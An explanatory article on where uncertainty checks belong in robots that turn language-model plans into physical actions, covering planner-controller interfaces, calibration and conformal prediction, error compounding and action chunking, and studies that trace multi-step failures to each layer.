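# Where to place uncertainty checks when language model plans become physical actions

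## The layers between an instruction and a robot's movement

Most robots that take instructions in ordinary language split the work between two pieces of software. The planner, a language model or a vision-language model (which also takes camera images), turns the instruction into steps. The controller turns each step into movement. It may be a skill that an engineer scripted, a motion planner that computes a path for the arm, or a learned model.

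Either part can be wrong. A wrong plan is the more awkward case because a competent controller will carry it out. Researchers have therefore added uncertainty checks, where the robot estimates how likely it is to be making a mistake and, if that likelihood is high enough, stops, asks a person, replans or slows down. A check can go almost anywhere between the spoken instruction and the motors, and its position determines which mistakes it can catch.

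### One command from start to finish

Suppose someone says "put the bowl in the microwave" to a kitchen robot, and there are two bowls on the counter, one metal and one plastic. (The example comes from KnowNo, a method that makes a robot ask for help when more than one plan looks plausible.)

In the perception layer, cameras and an image model describe the scene, and in poor light they may label the metal bowl "grey plastic bowl". The planner then picks a bowl and orders the steps: open the door, pick up the bowl, put it inside, close the door. Even with correct labels, it may pick the metal one. Each step, or subgoal, then crosses the interface, meaning whatever the planner passes to the controller. The planner may have chosen the plastic bowl but send only "pick up the bowl", which leaves out the choice. The controller combines that command with new camera images to produce arm movements,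 and it may close the gripper too high on the rim and drop the bowl. Finally, the motors move the arm, but a heavy bowl can make it sag below its target, so that the rim hits the door frame.

If a robot drops a bowl, anyone watching can see the error. If it puts a metal bowl in the microwave, the error isn't apparent until the bowl sparks, because the robot may have performed every movement perfectly.

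Song, Chen and colleagues (2025), in their survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation*, similarly separate high-level planning, low-level action modelling, and actuation-level control, which converts actions into position, velocity or torque commands for the joints. Real systems put the boundaries in different places, and some remove a boundary.

### The main architectures

An early design gives a language model a set of ready-made abilities. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises three such systems: SayCan selects among learned skills, Code as Policies writes programs that call the robot's control functions, and VoxPoser builds a spatial map of values for a motion planner to follow. A menu of skills is convenient for checking uncertainty because "pick up the metal bowl" and "pick up the plastic bowl" are separate entries, and the language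 model assigns each a probability.

A vision-language-action model (VLA), such as RT-2, OpenVLA or π0, can work without the planner because it is a single network that maps camera images and a written command directly to robot actions. Most VLAs predict an action chunk, a short run of actions that the robot wholly or partly executes before the next prediction. The related world action model predicts future video along with the actions. When a VLA runs without a planner, there is no written record of which bowl the robot has chosen, and the choice is visible only in the direction the arm starts to move.

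*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why VLAs struggle with long or indirect instructions on their own. Their training clips are short, and training a vision-language model on robot actions often destroys much of its original reasoning ability. The common remedy is to add a vision-language planner that directs the VLA. Hi Robot and Physical Intelligence's π0.5 both do this by generating language subgoals for a VLA.

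Its successor, π0.7 (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), adds an image. A high-level policy writes the next subtask, such as "open the fridge door". A separate model then generates an image of what the cameras should show shortly afterwards, because the words don't specify how the gripper should hold the handle. The VLA receives both the subtask and the image. The image helps with unusual instructions, but it is also one more model output that can be wrong.

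Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models work similarly. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the planner treats the VLA as a tool and commands it in plain language. Asked to pack for a trip to London, the planner sends "pack the rain jacket into the luggage", and the VLA breaks this down into "pick up the rain jacket from the wardrobe" and then "move the gripper to the left", so the controller does some planning too. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes the July 2026 planner, which hands execution to any VLA or robot function that a developer declares as a tool, and follows live video while the robot moves. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the family's newest VLA in November. Letting developers pair one planner with any controller is practical, but the planner may then be commanding an arm whose limits were not covered in its training.

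The quality of the VLA matters more than the quality of the planner. In Hu and colleagues' tests on a simulated two-armed robot, the small Gemini 2.5 Lite planned about as well as the much larger Pro, provided it could reason before answering. A smaller VLA did clearly worse than a larger one. A small VLA that they had trained further on demonstrations from the test simulator did worst, probably because the extra training made it less responsive to rephrased commands.

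Some systems pass no words between planner and controller. In Helix, Figure AI's design for humanoid robots, a slow vision-language model sends a fast action model an internal vector, a list of numbers with no fixed meaning to a human reader. Figure AI's announcement, *Helix*, describes continuous control of a humanoid's whole upper body, including individual fingers. *GR00T N1* (2025) similarly pairs a vision-language module with an action-generating network.

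Wei, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Libra-VLA*, object that nobody can interpret these vectors and that they become outdated, because they encode an image of a scene that has since changed. Their planner outputs coarse action tokens instead. It divides the range of each movement into a few bins and predicts a probability for each, which gives a rough direction that a second network refines. Their system averaged 97.2% on the LIBERO benchmark, against 96.9% for π0.5. That gap is too small to show that readable tokens improve performance, but the result suggests that they need not reduce it.

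Frontier models can also direct a robot themselves, without any robot training. This became a serious option in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Zhang and colleagues gave Astra three camera views and a function that moves a gripper to a chosen position and orientation. Ordinary software rejects invalid targets, plans the joint path, and reports how far the gripper ended up from its target. Over 2,100 simulated trials on 42 tasks, Astra's average success rate was 22.48%, higher than that of all 40 public robot policies on the same benchmark. GPT-5.5 reached 0.88% with the same interface.

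Astra's results varied widely by task, though. It aligned blocks in half its attempts, a task on which no public policy succeeded, but it never inserted tubes into a rack, which the best policy did 59.3% of the time. In one episode it knocked over a tower while reaching for the next block. The path-planning software does not guarantee a safe path, and unsafe actions damaged equipment in the team's tests on real hardware.

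Results are much better on tasks that mainly test memory. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026), Astra succeeded in 737 of 800 episodes.

Mixed designs are already common. *LEASH* (2026) describes one by the robotics company Galbot, in which the smaller model, π0.5, proposes action chunks and the larger one, Astra, checks them and accepts or corrects them. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) compared direct control with this kind of cooperation, and cooperation performed better overall in several of its manipulation studies. Results from one setup may not carry over to another. *JustRUA* (2026) lists five more systems built around general-purpose models, each with its own interfaces and perception, and cites a study of Claude models in which performance depended strongly on how the researchers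 had connected the model to the robot.

### Which interfaces a check can read

A check that sits between planner and controller can work only with what passes between them.

| What the planner passes on | Example | What an outside check can read |
|---|---|---|
| A skill from a menu | SayCan | The chosen skill and the probability of each alternative |
| Code | Code as Policies | Every line, before it runs |
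| A written subgoal | Hi Robot, π0.5, Gemini Robotics 1.5 | The wording, plus word probabilities if the model exposes them |
| A subgoal image | π0.7 | A picture of the intended result |
| A target position | GPT-6 Astra in Zhang and colleagues' tests | Coordinates, which software can compare with known limits |
| Coarse action tokens | Libra-VLA | A rough direction and the probability of each bin |
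| Internal vectors | Helix, GR00T N1 | Nothing directly; someone has to train a model to interpret them |

An instruction can be easy to read and still omit information the robot needs. "Pick up the bowl," for example, doesn't specify which bowl. Similarly, coordinates can be well within the arm's reach but be for the wrong bowl.

The VLA in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* offers another place to check for uncertainty, because it writes a short line of reasoning before it acts, which people can use to predict its next step. The lines "Quality: 5" and "Mistake: false" in the π0.7 prompt are requests to the model, not reports of its confidence. Ai and colleagues labelled their training data with quality scores and mistakes, and at run time they always ask for the top score and no mistakes, regardless of the state of the kitchen.

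### The control loop

Hu and colleagues show that most planner-and-VLA systems run the same loop. The robot takes an observation and adds it to the planner's memory. The planner samples a command. The controller acts on that command, again and again, with a new observation each time, until a stopping rule returns control to the planner. As a formula:

$$\pi(a \mid o_{\le t}, I) = \int \pi_{\text{VLA}}(a \mid o_t, l)\;\pi_{\text{VLM}}(l \mid \mathbf{o}, I)\,dl$$

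Here $I$ is the user's instruction, $l$ is the planner's command, $a$ is the action, $o_t$ is the current observation, and $\mathbf{o}$ is the planner's processed record of observations so far. The right-hand factor is the probability that the planner issues command $l$. The left-hand factor is the probability that the controller, given $l$, produces action $a$. The integral averages over all the commands the planner might issue. A real robot draws one command and keeps it until the stopping rule applies, without ever computing this average.

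Notice that $I$ does not appear in the controller's factor. If the planner has turned "the bowl" into "the metal bowl", the controller receives no trace of the original sentence, and nothing in its input could reveal the mistake. It does get fresh images, so it can react if the bowl has moved. (π0.7 is a partial exception: its prompt contains the overall task next to the current subtask.)

Hu and colleagues compared three rules for ending a step. The first is a fixed timer, which Helix uses. A timer takes little compute but doesn't detect whether the step worked. Hu and colleagues recommend setting it to leave 4 to 8 seconds between planner calls. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* uses the second rule, a success detector, which is a model that judges whether the step is finished. In the third, the planner predicts how long the step should take. This worked worst, probably because the controller's behaviour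 varies too much from one attempt to the next.

The lower layers run far faster. π0.7 predicts chunks of 50 actions and executes 15 or 25 of them before predicting again. Most of the robots in that work run at 50 actions per second, so a new chunk arrives every 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. A simple feedback controller then applies the actions at the joints. Figure AI's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a successor to Helix in which a slow system handles goals and language, a faster one sets joint targets 200 times a second, and a third handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second.

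These speeds limit what a check can do. With 4 seconds between planner calls, a 50-hertz robot carries out 200 actions from a single command. A check that runs only when the planner runs will miss a bowl that slips between calls. A check on every action chunk has a few tenths of a second, which rules out long reasoning by a large model. A check that runs 1,000 times a second has one millisecond each time. That is enough for simple arithmetic such as a safety filter (a layer that changes a proposed action as little as possible to keep the robot within set limits), but too short to work out what the user meant.

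### Signal, threshold and response

An uncertainty check has three parts: a signal of doubt, a threshold for that signal, and a response when the signal crosses the threshold. In *Calibrating World Action Models* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026), the signal is $q$, an estimate of the probability that the world action model will complete the task, given the current observation and the chunk it is about to execute. The threshold is a minimum acceptable probability, $\tau$. If $q$ falls below $\tau$, the response is to hand control of the arm to an agent built on GPT-6 Astra. The agent gives control back once $q$ reaches a second threshold, $\tau_{\text{back}}$, which is at least as high as $\tau$. Setting it higher keeps control from switching back and forth when $q$ hovers near $\tau$.

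Computing $q$ takes 1.6 milliseconds per chunk, so speed is not an obstacle. The timing of the handovers matters. With a 30% budget for calls to the agent, the check cut one model's failures on a simulated benchmark by 57.6%, compared with 16.3% when the calls were made at random.

The signal here comes from inside the controller, while the response comes from a general-purpose model that normally sits much higher up. It is common for the signal and the response to come from different layers. For example, uncertainty about the robot's grip can lead to a new plan, and uncertainty about the instruction can keep the arm from moving.

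### Kinds of uncertainty

No single response suits every doubt, and the two bowls show why.

If the user said "the bowl" and could have meant either of two bowls, the uncertainty is ambiguity about what the user wants, which a question can resolve but more camera images cannot. If the robot has mistaken metal for plastic, that is a perception error, and a question may not help because the user could say "the plastic one" and the robot would confidently pick up the metal one. A better view might help. Zhang and colleagues recorded Astra doing something similar. When a tube in one gripper blocked a camera, Astra followed general advice in its prompt and moved the camera on its other wrist to view the rack.

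A planning error is a bad decision made with good information, such as trying to put the bowl in the microwave before opening the door. This calls for a different plan. Controller incapability means the plan is fine but the arm can't carry it out, perhaps because the VLA wasn't trained on bowls with that kind of rim. The same command will usually fail again, so the robot needs another method or a person's help. Chance disturbances account for the remaining failures, such as when someone bumps the counter or the bowl slides on a wet patch. Trying again is often the right response to these.

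Researchers call doubt epistemic uncertainty when it comes from a lack of relevant training data, so more data can reduce it. The unfamiliar rim causes this kind of uncertainty, but the bumped counter and the user's vague sentence don't. In the case of the vague sentence, no amount of training data contains what this user had in mind today.

These are hard to tell apart from the outside. When Astra lifted objects to the wrong height or approached at the wrong angle, Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether it lacked physical knowledge, misread the images, or was hampered by the interface they had given it. Developers have begun to test for some of these distinctions. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that measures, among other things, whether a planner can predict that a task is impossible and whether it asks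 for human help when uncertain.

### Calibration

An uncertainty signal is easiest to use when it is calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence matches how often the system is right. When a calibrated robot reports a 70% chance of success, it succeeds about 70% of the time.

In Li and colleagues' system, $q$ is a calibrated probability, so setting the threshold $\tau$ to 0.6 means the robot does not continue with less than a 60% chance of success. An operator can weigh that risk against the drawbacks of calling the agent. Many other detectors output an anomaly score with no such interpretation, so an operator needs experience with the particular robot to know whether a score of 3.2 is alarming or routine.

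Calibration alone is not enough, however. A robot that succeeds 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence before every attempt is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding when to stop. The signal also has to be higher before successes than before failures.

### Conformal prediction

Language models often state badly calibrated probabilities. Conformal prediction can still guarantee a chosen error rate by using held-out examples to set a threshold. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, keeps these calibration examples separate from the model's training data.

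Suppose a planner scores a short list of possible next steps, and the designer accepts a 20% error rate. The designer collects 19 situations in which the correct step is known. For each one, the score is 1 minus the probability that the planner gave to the correct step, so a high score means that the planner was badly wrong. The designer sorts the 19 scores from smallest to largest and takes as the threshold the one at position

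$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil = \lceil 20 \times 0.8 \rceil = 16,$$

where $n$ is the number of calibration examples and $\varepsilon$ is the error rate. Say the 16th smallest score is 0.70. From then on the robot keeps every option whose score is at most 0.70, which is every option with a probability of at least 0.30. The options that remain form the prediction set.

In the kitchen example, the planner gives 0.50 to the plastic bowl, 0.35 to the metal bowl, and 0.15 to all other options combined. Both bowls stay in the set, so the robot asks which one to use. If the user had said "the plastic bowl", the planner might have given it 0.90, leaving one option, and the robot would have gone ahead. The set can also be empty, for instance when four options get 0.25 each, and a sensible designer treats that as uncertainty too.

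The choice of position 16 follows from ranking a new situation's score together with the 19 old ones. If all 20 scores come from the same distribution, the new score is equally likely to hold any of the 20 ranks (leaving ties aside), so it has a 16 in 20 chance of being among the lowest 16. The prediction set therefore contains the correct step 80% of the time. This holds even if the planner's probabilities are poor, but a poor planner produces bigger sets, so the robot asks more questions.

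Guaranteeing a lower error rate requires more examples. With 19 examples, the lowest error rate that can be guaranteed is 5%, and the threshold is then the worst score among them. A 1% error rate requires at least 99 examples.

The 80% is also an average over possible calibration sets and over situations. With only 19 calibration examples, the true rate for a particular robot has a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. If two thirds of commands are easy and the set of candidate steps contains the right one for 95% of them, the overall rate is 80% even if the rate for the hard third is 50%.

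The 80% guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. If a designer collects the 19 examples in one kitchen and then sends the robot to another, with enamel bowls and different habits of speech, the distribution shifts. The threshold is still 0.70 and the robot still produces neat-looking sets, but the guarantee no longer holds. Even without a shift, it covers only the choice of step, so the gripper can still drop the plastic bowl when the set correctly contains only that bowl.

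## How errors pass from plan to action and build up

A controller that is good at single steps can still fail most multi-step tasks. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) started with a VLA that succeeded at 80% of single-step kitchen tasks in a simulator, then added a planner above it. The combined system completed 19 of 100 attempts across 20 longer tasks, each with 2 to 15 subtasks in different parts of the kitchen.

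To find out why, they reviewed the 81 failures using the videos, the planner's messages and the simulator's record of where everything was. They attributed each failure to the earliest error that the robot never corrected. If a robot drops a cup, picks it up again and then misses the shelf, that counts as a placing error. Three runs of the coding agent Codex proposed the labels, and people checked them. On a sample of 30 failures, three reviewers all agreed on 26.

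Planning accounted for 17 of the 81 failures, navigation and the robot's standing position for 21, and manipulation for 43.

### Five routes across the interface

The metal bowl in the microwave is an example of a wrong subgoal carried out well. In many of the planning failures Wang and colleagues report, the VLA already had the skills it needed, but the planner named the wrong object or called a skill at the wrong stage. Often the planner had failed to account for what earlier steps had changed. A check on movement quality will probably miss these errors because the movement is fine.

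In the opposite case, the subgoal is good but the controller can't carry it out. For example, the gripper may close slightly to one side of the handle, or the robot may misjudge where the handle is. These failures were the largest group in the kitchen study. A check inside the controller is more likely to catch them than any other kind, because they show up in the movement itself.

A subgoal can also be right but worded in a way that the controller doesn't handle. Hu and colleagues built an extreme example, a scripted controller that used exact information from the simulator and completed nearly every command it could parse. The controller did nothing if a sentence lacked the verbs and nouns on its list. With a well-designed planning set-up above it, it completed about 95% of a set of hard, long tasks. Removing parts of that set-up, such as the written scene description or the memory of earlier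 steps, could cut success to almost zero, even though the arm was just as skilful.

Subgoals can also put the robot in positions where the controller has never trained. In *LLM-guided Planar Loco-Manipulation for Quadruped Robots*, Jetti, Khayyat and colleagues (2026) gave a four-legged robot two skills, walking and pushing, and a small language model that chose the skill, the object and the target coordinates. The pushing policy had learned to push mostly with the left side of the robot's body. On one new task, the planner's walking targets left the robot facing the wrong way, with the object on its right. On another, they left it at a distance from the object that was not covered in the pushing policy's training. The planner chose the right order of skills in all ten trials of these two tasks, but the robot completed the task in only four.

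Neither part looks faulty here when tested alone. The robot walked where it was told, and the pushing policy works from its usual starting positions. The planner's confidence doesn't reveal the mismatch either. It gave its first choice of skill and object an average token probability of 0.92, but that number doesn't measure whether the spot it later picks suits the pushing policy. In many of the 21 navigation failures in the kitchen study, the robot similarly reached the right counter but stopped where its arm couldn't do the next job.

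Finally, a step can fail while the planner proceeds as if it had succeeded. In *Hierarchical Vision-Language Planning for Multi-Step Humanoid Manipulation*, Schakkal, Zandonati and colleagues (2025) used a vision-language model to judge from short clips of a humanoid, about once a second, whether each step was complete. The model sometimes classified a bag resting on the edge of a table as safely placed. After such an error, every later step starts from a situation that the plan doesn't allow for. Hu and colleagues found that frequent false "completed" signals did far more damage than missed completions.

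In *HELM*, Zeng, Ding and colleagues (2026) labelled 83 failed episodes of the vision-language-action model OpenVLA, and 26% of the labels were for continuing from a state that a failed action had already spoiled. (They report this as a share of episodes, but the three categories add up to exactly 100% even though some episodes had several labels.) A robot can also fail by repeating an action that succeeded. In one of their examples, the robot put a mug in a cabinet, lost the record of doing so, and spoiled the result by trying to place the mug again.

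### Ten steps at 95%

Suppose each step of a ten-step task succeeds 95% of the time, and one failed step ruins the task. The chance of finishing is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60.$$

Now add a check that catches 80% of failures, and a recovery routine that fixes 90% of the failures it catches. If $p$ is the original success rate of a step, $d$ the share of failures detected and $r$ the share of those that the robot recovers from, the new rate is

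$$p' = p + (1-p)\,d\,r = 0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.986,$$

and the whole task succeeds $0.986^{10} \approx 87\%$ of the time. An imperfect check has removed about two thirds of the task failures.

The other 13% of tasks fail, mostly without the check detecting it. At each step, the check misses a failure in 1 attempt in 100, and in 0.4 in 100 it detects the failure but recovery doesn't work. Over the ten steps, about 9% of tasks fail undetected and about 4% end in a detected failure, when the robot could at least stop and call someone. Perfect recovery would raise task success only to 90%, whereas perfect detection would raise it to 95%.

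This leaves out false alarms. If the check also flags 5% of the steps that went well, it produces 4.75 false alarms and 4 real ones per 100 steps, so more than half of the robot's interruptions would be unnecessary.

The 90% recovery rate is also optimistic. Zeng and colleagues tested recovery in simulation by moving an object up to 5 centimetres, or switching the gripper's state, between two subgoals. OpenVLA recovered 12.3% of the time. Adding a memory, a failure predictor and a routine for returning to an earlier state raised the rate to 54.2%. With these recovery rates, the formula gives task success of 63% and 75%. The rates come from one kind of disturbance, so the results are only a rough guide, but they suggest that a robot gains very little from detecting failures it can't fix.

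In Schakkal and colleagues' tests, a real humanoid robot picked up a bag in 27 of 30 trials and placed it in 25 of 30. Multiplying the two rates predicts 75% success for the full sequence, which worked in 29 of 40 trials, or 73%. The match is encouraging, but with 40 trials the measured rate is uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way.

The kitchen result is harder to interpret because multiplying the success rates of each step could produce the drop to 19% without any new kind of failure. At 80% per step, a seven-step task would succeed 21% of the time and an eight-step task 17%. Wang and colleagues argue that the drop reflects more than weak manipulation. Their 38 planning and navigation failures support that, but the size of the drop alone doesn't.

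### What independence leaves out

Multiplying the rates assumes that the chance of success at one step doesn't depend on what happened at the others. In practice, failures cluster. Suppose every step succeeds in half of all kitchens, and each step succeeds 90% of the time in the other half. The average step still succeeds 95% of the time, but the average task succeeds 67% of the time, not the 60% that multiplying gives, and tasks in the harder kitchens succeed only 35% of the time.

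Clustering of that kind makes the average look better. It is more worrying when the same problem causes both a failure and an error in the check on it. If poor light leads the robot to label the metal bowl "grey plastic bowl", a success detector using the same camera will probably report that the plastic bowl is in the microwave. Using a second model doesn't necessarily solve this, because planners, VLAs and success detectors are often built from the same or similar vision-language models and may have learned the same mistakes. In Hu and colleagues' standard set-up, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the scene descriptions and also planned from them.

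Wang and colleagues' remedies for the kitchen robot have a similar weakness. One checks whether the robot is close enough to its target and another corrects the gripper's position, but both find the target with the same pair of image models. If those models outline the wrong bowl, the robot will stand close enough to that bowl and line up its gripper with it.

Suppose two in five failures come from misperceptions that the check shares, so it catches none of those and 80% of the rest. Its overall detection rate falls to 48%, and success on the ten-step task falls from 87% to 75%. Testing the planner and the check separately won't reveal this overlap, so a team has to count how often the check passes failures that the team's own planner and controller produce.

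Recovery has the same problem. The formula treats a second attempt as independent of the first, but if the robot is standing in the wrong place, or the VLA doesn't respond properly to the command, the second attempt will probably fail for the same reason.

### How small errors grow inside the controller

So far a step has counted as one event, but it contains hundreds of actions, and errors can build up among those as well.

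VLAs learn largely by imitating demonstrations. If the arm drifts a centimetre from the demonstrated path, the next camera image looks slightly unlike the training data, so the next action is slightly worse and takes the arm further off the path. Researchers call this compounding error.

The older theory was fairly reassuring. It dealt with discrete actions, such as chess moves or words, where the learner either matches the expert or doesn't. Suppose the learner makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each of $T$ steps, and that, at worst, a mistake spoils every step from then on. The expected number of spoiled steps is at most

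$$\varepsilon\,(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1) = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}.$$

If each step of a 100-step plan has a 0.1% chance of a mistake, and a mistake spoils every step after it, about 5 steps will be spoiled on average. The damage grows with the square of the plan's length, which is serious but manageable. Ross and Bagnell proved a bound of this kind in 2010. In 2024, Foster and colleagues showed that with the loss function commonly used to train language models, a longer sequence may add no penalty.

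In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) explain why these results don't carry over to robot arms. The results depend on the learner matching the expert exactly most of the time. A learner can match a chess move exactly, but if the expert moves the gripper 31.2 millimetres, the learner will almost always be slightly off. Rounding the movements into bins doesn't solve the problem, because the rounding errors can compound too.

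Their main theorem describes a family of control problems in which the learner does well on the states that the expert visited. With $n$ demonstrations, its error there is at most a constant times $\varepsilon_n$, which shrinks as $n$ grows. When the learner runs by itself for $H$ steps, however, its error on at least one problem in the family is no smaller than

$$C \min\left\{1.05^{H}\,\varepsilon_n,\ \frac{1}{ML^2}\right\},$$

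where $C$ is a constant, $L$ limits how steeply the learner's actions can change as the state changes, and $M$ limits how sharply that slope can bend. The error grows exponentially until it reaches the ceiling on the right. The factor $1.05^H$ doubles about every 14 steps and passes 130 after 100 steps. Collecting enough data to halve $\varepsilon_n$ therefore buys only 14 more steps. The 1.05 comes from a mathematical construction, though, and isn't a measurement of any robot.

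This is surprising because the systems in the proof are stable. A disturbance dies away both when nobody acts and when the expert is in control. Errors grow because of the learner's own corrections. The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert, and the learner can't tell from the demonstrations which system it is in. Each expert's corrections stabilise its own system but destabilise the other, so whatever the learner copies, small errors grow in one of the two. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but it wouldn't imitate either expert.

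Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated such a system. Ordinary imitation built up large errors. Sending random commands, or none, was worse at first but ended up better than every policy learned from the expert.

The theorem applies only to a learner that doesn't know how the system responds to actions and learns only from expert data, with no practice of its own. The learner's policy must be smooth and depend only on the current state, and any randomness in its actions must be the same in every state. Many current robot policies break at least one of these conditions. For instance, some generate actions with a diffusion model, which can vary its randomness from state to state. The theorem therefore doesn't show that these policies must fail in this way.

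The same work also shows that if the system is unstable, no method that learns from expert data alone can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case. But if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path, even plain imitation avoids most of this growth. The robot can then copy how people recovered from small mistakes.

### Why action chunks help, and what they cost

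Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that executing several actions as a chunk, without checking new observations in between, can reduce drift. The policy doesn't react to new observations during a chunk, so one bad correction can't lead straight to another. If the system is stable, the existing deviation also shrinks by some factor $\rho$ at each step, so little of it remains by the end of a long enough chunk.

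The required length is roughly

$$\ell > \frac{\log K}{\log(1/\rho)},$$

where $K$ depends on how strongly the policy reacts to changes in state and how much a disturbance can swell before it fades. If $K$ were 50 and deviations shrank by 20% at each step, 18 actions would be enough. Even if $K$ were 2,500, the answer would only double. For chunks longer than this, the error over the whole run is at most a constant multiple of the error on the demonstrations, however long the task is.

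The robot gets this protection only if it executes the chunk, not if it predicts 16 actions, uses one and then predicts again. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on a simulated tool-hanging task, executing slightly longer chunks greatly improved success, while the number of actions the model predicted mattered much less.

The system also has to be stable without the policy's feedback. Arms that take position commands for the gripper usually meet this condition, because a fast low-level controller keeps pulling the arm towards the commanded position. For less stable systems, Zhang and colleagues instead recommend disturbing the expert's movements in some demonstrations and recording the action the expert intended at each point, so that the learner sees how to get back on course.

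Chunks delay uncertainty checks that read the policy's predictions, because these checks get new information only when the policy makes a new prediction. The delay is a fraction of a second for π0.7, but 2 seconds for Schakkal and colleagues' humanoid, which used chunks of 50 joint targets at 25 per second. That is long enough for a bag to slip and reach the floor. A separate monitor can interrupt the chunk, but it needs its own information, such as force readings or live video. Chunks much longer than the required length add little stability, so it makes sense to keep them short.

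### Changing one part at a time

Hu and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the most systematic comparison of planners and controllers, using a simulated two-armed robot at a table. They tested five short tasks ("put the banana in the bowl"), five long ones ("put all the cubes into the green cup") and five that required some reasoning ("put the sourest fruit in the bowl"). Each configuration had 200 trials per task, of two minutes each. When they changed one component, they kept the others fixed, normally with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the planner and a 3-billion-parameter VLA as the controller.

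| Configuration | Short tasks | Long tasks | Reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite planner, reasoning off | 70.5% | 48.7% | 58.5% |
| Flash-Lite planner, reasoning on | 74.4% | 58.2% | 75.2% |
| Flash planner, reasoning on | 75.8% | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Pro planner, reasoning on | 70.1% | 53.1% | 74.4% |
| 1-billion-parameter VLA | 63.4% | 41.3% | 66.9% |
| The same VLA, fine-tuned in the test simulator | 54.6% | 7.5% | 43.0% |
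| No planner | 69.6% | 25.3% | 50.9% |
| Naive planner set-up | 69.6% | 40.6% | 66.5% |
| Best planner set-up | 78.2% | 67.1% | 80.9% |

Four of the long tasks involve two placements and one involves three, so multiplying the short-task success rates gives a rough prediction for the long tasks. The prediction is about 55% for the 3-billion-parameter VLA, which achieved 52.4%, and 37% for the smaller VLA, which achieved 41.3%. For the fine-tuned VLA, the prediction is 27%, but the actual rate was 7.5%. Something besides repeated ordinary failures must have lowered the rate. This fits Hu and colleagues' suspicion about rephrased commands, since a planner constantly rephrases them.

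They tested this more directly in another simulator with different models, Qwen3-VL planners and the VLA π0.5. The tasks described objects indirectly, for example as "the condiment you would put on a hot dog", so the planner had to work out the object and name it for the VLA. Fine-tuning π0.5 on a single instruction cut success from 73.3% to 32.0%. Increasing the planner from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters made no clear difference. Developers often fine-tune a VLA on demonstrations from the place where it will work, so they could easily make this mistake. Testing only the fine-tuned instruction wouldn't reveal the drop in success.

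The last three rows of the table compare whole systems with the same VLA. In the naive set-up, the planner had raw images and a fixed timer, but no memory or reasoning. The best set-up added reasoning, text descriptions of what was touching what, lessons from earlier episodes, and a success detector. The naive planner did no better than the VLA alone on short tasks, but the best set-up more than doubled the VLA's success rate on long tasks.

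Some of that advantage came from contact information that only a simulator can supply. On a real robot, without that information, the best set-up put 12 of 15 fruits on plates of the matching colour, compared with 9 for the naive set-up and 3 for the VLA alone. Each set-up had only five trials, but they ranked in the same order as in simulation. The study used static scenes and ignored delays, so it may overstate how well planners that take time to reason perform.

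### Why the weakest layer differs

Studies that trace failures to their source disagree about which layer is to blame.

In *CEER*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a simulated humanoid carry boxes around a room. They attributed 10 of its 19 failures (52.6%) to the language model, whose errors in angle and distance caused unstable grasps. In the 11 failures of Schakkal and colleagues' humanoid, by contrast, the learned skills were the most common cause, followed by the monitor, which marked steps complete too early, and then the planner.

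The planner in Jetti and colleagues' quadruped seems to have contributed to most of the robot's failures, even though it almost always chose the right skills. In 45 trials on the real robot, it chose the correct sequence of skills 44 times, but the robot completed the task only 34 times. (KnowNo's results also show a gap between choosing the right plan and completing the task.) Of the 11 failures, one was a wrong sequence, three came from the pushing policy, and seven occurred when the planner chose the right skills but gave them bad coordinates. One of those seven targets left the object blocking the robot's way, and the other six put the robot in positions that the pushing policy handled badly. Jetti and colleagues point out that those six could count against either layer, because the planner shouldn't have sent the robot there and a better pushing policy would have handled those positions.

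*NovaPlan* (2026) describes a robot that generates video of the task and converts the motion in it into movement. Perception was the weakest part, with failure rates of 20.0% for tracking objects in three dimensions and 12.9% for estimating depth. Video generation had no failures, partly because the system discards infeasible videos and generates new ones before the robot moves, which shows that a check can make the layer before it look more reliable than it is.

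| System | What the planner had to supply | Most common source of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' kitchen robot | The next subtask | Manipulation (43 of 81) |
| Luo and colleagues' humanoid | Skills, angles and distances | The planner's numbers (10 of 19) |
| Schakkal and colleagues' humanoid | The order of a few skills | The learned skills |
| Jetti and colleagues' quadruped | Skills, objects and coordinates | The planner's coordinates (7 of 11) |
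| *NovaPlan* | A video of the task | 3D object tracking |

Much of the disagreement comes from how each system divides the work. Luo and colleagues used a language model to generate precise geometry and one pre-programmed grasp for everything, so planning was the hard part. Schakkal and colleagues needed little more than "pick, then place" from their planner, and trained the robot's skills on only 30 demonstrations. Jetti and colleagues supplied exact object positions from a motion-capture system, which removed most perception errors.

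The number of failures attributed to each stage also depends on the rule for assigning them. *NovaPlan* assigns a failure to the first stage whose output the next stage can't use, so it can separate bad depth estimates from bad tracking. Wang and colleagues count errors in locating the target as manipulation failures. Under *NovaPlan*'s rule, some of their 43 manipulation failures would probably count as perception failures.

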